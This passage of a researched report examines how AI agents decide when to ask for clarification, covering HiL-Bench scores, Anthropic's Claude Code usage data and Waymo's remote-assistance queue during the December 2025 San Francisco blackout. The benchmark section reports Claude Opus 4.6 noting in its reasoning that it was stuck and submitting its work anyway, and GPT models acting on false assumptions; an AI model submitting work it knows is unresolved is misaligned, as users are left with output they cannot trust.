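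- In 42% of cases, information is missing. A request might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining how quick.
- In 36%, the request is ambiguous. People disagree about which countries belong to the Middle East, for example.
- In 22%, the instructions contradict each other. One request asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Many blockers become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions at the start, and has to keep checking whether it knows enough to continue.

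The agent asks questions through a tool that passes each one to another LLM, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If the question matches a blocker, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question", even when the question is nearly right. Tang and colleagues' participants might have withheld answers out of impatience, which the tool never does.

Elfeki and colleagues measure asking with two percentages. *Recall* is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that address a blocker. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

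Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that finds the same four with five questions scores 80%.

They kept a task only if models nearly always failed it without asking questions and at least one model could nearly always solve it when given all the information. In the table, a model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts.

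| Model | Database: passes with full information | Database: passes when it must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Coding: passes with full information | Coding: passes when it must ask | Coding: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 18.8% | 72% | 3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 28.7% | 64% | 2% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 52.7% | 88% | 7% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 69% | 12% | 28.2% |

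Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Database tasks have about four blockers each, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 62% of them overall. If it had an independent 62% chance of finding each one, it would find all four in 15% of attempts and would succeed at least once in three attempts 38% of the time, which matches its actual score. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4-Pro less than 1%, but it scored 17%, so the blockers in some tasks must be much easier to find than in others.

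The coding results don't fit very well with Elfeki and colleagues' claim that asking well and finishing the task are tightly linked. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks but had the lowest Ask-F1. Its score was low because only 28% of its questions were relevant, and irrelevant questions don't stop an agent from succeeding. Ask-F1 also treats all blockers alike, which is reasonable here because each one is essential. But the metric would be a poor guide for the dispatcher's agent, which could score well by asking about facts that hardly affect the plan.

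The researchers also used an LLM to classify over 3,600 failures. The two GPT models mostly acted on false assumptions and rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the problem more often. But in 45% of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway, so noticing uncertainty is evidently not enough to make an agent ask.

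### Teaching a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a successful question is worth about 0.55 points, so the model gains on average by asking whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of succeeding. Like the kitchen robot's threshold, these rewards determine when a question is worth asking, but they stay the same however serious a mistake would be.

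The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. In both cases, precision, recall and the pass rate rose. Each version also improved on the kind of task it wasn't trained on, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognizing uncertainty that it can't resolve alone.

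That is plausible, but both sets of tasks used the same answering tool. The model may also have learned what sort of question the tool accepts, which would carry over. A test with people answering would help separate the two explanations.

An agent's instructions may cause some of the failure. The software around a model, called a *harness*, gives it tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench in May 2026. With its default instructions, the Codex agent using GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks and asked an average of 0.5 questions per attempt. After the researchers gave it a new tool for asking questions and told it that it would fail if it didn't ask, it passed 53% and asked an average of 4.7 questions.

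The changes had less effect on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, whose pass rate rose from 3% to 15%. It often tried to infer answers from existing code instead of asking, and a stricter rule against such inferences helped more than a stronger order to ask. Both agents had built-in tools for asking questions but rarely used them, partly because some harnesses discourage questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code. The 7% therefore reflects GPT-5.5's default behavior in that harness, and it can do much better.

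### From 28% to 80% in a few months

Newer models have beaten the spring results. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, passing 27.67% of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 24.33%. By 22 October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%. The margins of error are four to five percentage points. If the ranking still uses the same measure, the best score has almost tripled.

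So at least one leading model can now do well on HiL-Bench, but it is less clear why the scores rose. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and the experiment with Qwen3 32B showed that developers can train for exactly this kind of question. Scale Labs tries to prevent direct practice by allowing a model into its rankings only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, but developers could still train on similar tasks that they wrote themselves.

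That would help users with similar problems, but it might not help a dispatcher, whose agent has to work out which of many possible facts would change the plan. Tang and colleagues' results are more recent than most of the HiL-Bench scores. The four models they tested did badly, but none of them is among the three that now lead the HiL-Bench ranking, and it isn't known how those three would do with the rides.

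### How often Claude Code stops to ask

In real use, at least one agent asks questions quite often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. It counted *turns*, each of which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic shows the exact rates only in a chart. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cosmic, gives them as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions on the most complex tasks.

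People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

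Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of these stops and interruptions:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
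| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before coding, may affect the rates.

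### Why an agent can ask often and still ask badly

Suppose Claude Code takes 100 turns on complex tasks, and 30 of them contain a gap that only the user can fill. It asks a question in 16 turns. If all 16 questions address a gap, it finds 53% of the gaps. If only half do, it finds 27%. The usage data would look the same in both cases, because they include the questions an agent asks but not the ones it should have asked.

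The two kinds of evidence also concern different questions. Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, which is mainly what HiL-Bench tests. An agent has to know what the choices are to offer a choice between two approaches, but the dispatcher's agent doesn't know there is a choice to make.

Users also correct an agent as they go. Anthropic's later report *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If Claude Code doesn't ask a question it should have, the user may supply the fact in her next message. By contrast, the agent in HiL-Bench gets only the information it asks for, and the main score in Ask2Decide comes from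 the agent's first plan.

Finally, important information is probably missing far more often in these tests than in ordinary work. Elfeki and colleagues discarded every task that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking, and Tang and colleagues wrote hidden facts into all 43 of their tasks. An agent that fails most of these tasks might still do well in an office where requests are usually complete. Neither benchmark can measure how often real requests lack something important, or how users would feel about extra questions.

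The usage data have the opposite weakness. They come from real work, but from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and Claude classified them. Software is also easier to check than a staffing plan, since a programmer can run it to see whether it works. Anthropic had no data for either report on what happened after a session ended. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users leave Claude Code alone in more than 90% of its steps. Some of those steps were correct, but users may have missed mistakes in others.

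The interruptions are the closest thing to a record of questions that Claude Code failed to ask. In nearly a third of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. The agent might have obtained some of that information earlier by asking. But the user may also have been correcting an ordinary programming error, or may have thought of the relevant fact only after seeing the work. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check what the user knew when the session began.

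## Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout: when many agents ask at once

The agents in those tests often failed to ask for guidance, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis asked so often on 20 December 2025 that the people who answer them couldn't keep up. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights had gone dark.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car that is unsure may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car but doesn't take control of it. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days after the outage began, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But requests for confirmation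 rose sharply, answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

### What happened that evening

Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, give a more exact account. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the city's emergency dispatchers, fire department and transport staff in February.

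| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some signals go dark, but the cars have no "notable issues" with them for several hours | Waymo |
| 2:18 | Fire crews set out for the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 5:00 | Requests rise well above their usual level and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
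| 5:32 | Fire crews set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the units. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo | SFMTA |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and begins to park its cars or call them back | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so they averaged nearly two stops each, but some accounts of the city's hearing in March mistakenly reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to collect the car. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so dividing it by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate.

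The city's records, which are independent of Waymo's, list 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. SFMTA warns that these figures are probably too low, because staff were dealing with the emergency instead of writing reports.

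Waymo is the only source for the 7,000 crossings, the number of stops and how the stops ended. It is also the only source for the explanation that requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, since it has not published how many requests there were or how long they waited. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's explanation fits its own figures better, because most of the stopped cars eventually drove on. But its claim that the cars had no notable problems before about five o'clock is hard to reconcile with the car at the substation, or with the hotline calls that began around three.

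### A question that makes sense for one car

Suppose a car at a dark traffic signal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake if it goes ahead alone, and that such a mistake is as bad as delaying one vehicle by 10,000 minutes. Going ahead alone is then as bad, on average, as delaying one vehicle by 10 minutes. A remote worker can prevent the mistake, but waiting for the answer holds up this car and one behind it. If the answer takes half a minute, the two cars lose one minute in total. Asking is worthwhile as long as the answer comes within five minutes.

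A hypothetical fleet contains 30,000 such cars, many more than Waymo has. On an ordinary day, each car has a 1 in 1,500 chance of needing help in any given minute, so about 20 requests arrive per minute. The causes are unrelated, such as a double-parked lorry on one street and a burst pipe on another, so the total hardly ever rises above 40. A staff that can answer 100 requests a minute seems more than sufficient.

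A blackout makes many of the cars uncertain at the same time and for the same reason. Suppose 150 requests now arrive every minute. The staff answer 100 of them, so the queue grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 requests are waiting and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front, at which point asking no longer pays. After 30 minutes, 1,500 are waiting and a new request waits 15 minutes. The car then incurs a cost of 30 to avoid an expected loss of 10. (A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue of a smaller fleet would level off sooner, but only because much of the fleet had stopped moving.)

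The delay a query causes therefore depends on how many other cars are asking. At 90 requests a minute there would be almost no queue. Above 100, each extra request delays every request behind it by 0.6 seconds, the time it takes to answer one. If the surge lasts another half hour, 4,500 more requests will arrive, so a single question will add a total of 45 minutes to other cars' waits, which a car ignores if it considers only its own delay.

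Telling every car the length of the queue would not fully solve the problem. Cars would keep asking until the wait reached five minutes, at which point asking would gain them nothing. The staff would be answering 100 questions a minute, and none of the cars would be better off for having asked. If only 100 cars a minute asked, each would get its answer quickly and save about 9.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. SFMTA draws a similar lesson for regulators and wants each company's emergency plans to match the size of its fleet, because the risk to the whole system grows with the number of vehicles.

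The blackout also caused a surge in 911 calls. The city received 3,978 that day, about 40% more than usual, while some of its dispatchers were on hold with Waymo.

### Stopping to wait is also a choice

In the off-switch game, a robot does no harm while it waits for an answer, but a car waiting at a junction gets in other people's way. The five-minute limit assumed one vehicle behind the car. With ten, the limit falls to 55 seconds, and if one of them is an ambulance, the car should not be stopped there at all.

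Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, raised this point soon after the outage in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He says he doesn't know what a Waymo car does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or brings itself to a safe stop, it belongs in level 4 of the standard scale of driving automation. If it just pauses in a lane of moving traffic, which a human driver would not do, he thinks level 3 is arguably the right label. Waymo confirmed in a later filing that its cars wait until a remote worker deals with their requests, and that some did so at junctions.

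Stopped cars can also make other cars stop. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require answering one particular car's request first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car separately. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a similar jam after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026. A disabled Waymo car left a line of others waiting behind it, and human drivers were slow to realize that they had to overtake them.

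### Ways to shorten the queue

Hiring more staff is the most obvious remedy. In the invented example, a staff that could answer 150 requests a minute would prevent the queue, but it would be busy only 13% of the time on ordinary days, and a larger blackout would still overwhelm it. Calling in reserves is cheaper but slower. If the company doubled its staff after 30 minutes, clearing the backlog would take another 30 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo gave a figure of about 70 remote workers for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports this as the number Waymo employs, while CBS News reports it as the number on duty at any time, which would mean a much larger total staff.

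The company can also answer the most urgent requests first. Suppose ten of the 150 cars asking each minute are blocking an emergency route. If staff always answer these first, the ten cars hardly wait at all, and after 30 minutes an ordinary request waits just under 17 minutes instead of 15, which is well worth it. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had created such a system for sorting operational problems. But staff need to know which cars are blocking ambulances, and on 20 December the people who could have told them were on hold.

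A time limit lets each car leave the queue, as the transfer-of-control strategies did for office assistants. If every car gave up after two minutes, about a third would get no answer. Those cars would need a safe default, such as treating the junction as a four-way stop or pulling over if there is room. A car that learned the expected wait as soon as it asked could use its default immediately if the wait was too long. It could also ask before it reached the junction, while it still had somewhere to pull over, much like the branching plans for driving.

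None of this reduces the number of questions, although many of the cars need the same information. If a worker confirms that the power is out across a district, the company can send that answer to every car there. A second worker who confirms it adds nothing, like the contractor's second spy. In the example, the queue disappears if a shared answer makes a third of the requests unnecessary. A shared answer wouldn't cover whether a police officer is directing traffic at the next junction, so some cars would still have to ask. A mistake in a shared answer also affects more cars at once. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, separate answers mislead one or two of the 150 cars each minute, while a shared answer has a 1% chance of misleading them all.

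Accurate information about outages can let a car decide without asking. A single dark signal is unusual and might mean that the car has misread the scene, but in a blackout the car should expect dark signals. If knowing about the outage cut the chance of a serious mistake to 1 in 10,000, going ahead would have an expected loss of 1. That is no more than the loss from asking on a quiet day, so the car would have no reason to ask even if the staff were free. But information about an outage can be wrong. On the evening of the blackout, Waymo learned that the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

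Waymo has mainly responded by sharing information. In December it announced a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". Its January filing describes two more tools that it says are already in place. One alerts staff to a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and the other lets them mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests from cars there. These should work better than extra staff as the fleet grows, because marking a region once can help any number of cars. Only another large blackout would show how well they work.

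If the mobile network fails, cars can't reach remote staff or receive new information, so they need a default behavior that works without either. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

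### The critics and Waymo's replies

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

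At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. That is a fair reason to finish trips already under way, but a weaker one for starting new ones. In the hypothetical queue, stopping after five minutes would leave 250 requests waiting instead of 1,500. Even a prompt suspension takes time to work because cars on their way to a depot still have to cross junctions where the signals are out, which may be why the city's reports peaked after 5:55.

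City officials complained most about how hard it was to reach the company. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive himself. SFMTA adds that there had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without an effective response during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Cooper took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" and said that Waymo had since improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

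Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, objected that firefighters and police had become Waymo's "default roadside assistance", and Waymo accepted that clearing its cars shouldn't be their job. When Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the city could rely on remote workers in the Philippines, the company replied that their location had made no difference. That is probably true if the problem was a queue, because a queue depends on how many people are answering and how fast they work. The city also asked Waymo to connect its "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software, but Cooper said he couldn't commit to that.

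### New rules for emergencies

Eight weeks later, the state made something close to that request compulsory. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars electronically. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. They must also answer emergency services within 30 seconds and report when their vehicles become immobilized. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet for public safety. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

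The 30-second rule covers calls from emergency services, not requests from cars, so a company could comply by answering every firefighter immediately while its cars waited 15 minutes for advice. In its announcement, the DMV mentions training and qualifications for remote workers, but no minimum number of them. An order to leave an area is also of little use if the car is stuck in a jam.

The jam on 4 July came three days after the emergency provisions took effect. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for stronger standards, including proof that driverless systems can handle large incidents, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. His letter cited reports that the manual override, which lets emergency workers move a car, had not worked properly. Waymo replied that it had supported some of the city's biggest events and would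 keep working with city agencies.

According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill SB 1246 would require companies to move a car that blocks a lane or junction within five minutes of detecting the problem if it can still drive, and within 30 minutes if it needs a tow. Such a rule would give companies a reason to shorten their cars' waits, whether through more staff, a time limit or better information.

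The Public Utilities Commission has moved more slowly. Waymo told it that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed addressing in the current rule-making, while the city wanted disaster planning to come first. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026), proposed in September, deals with permits, exemptions and airports, and its list of issues doesn't include blackouts or emergency plans. In August the commission had approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The company plans to expand gradually, but a larger fleet will send more requests in the next blackout.
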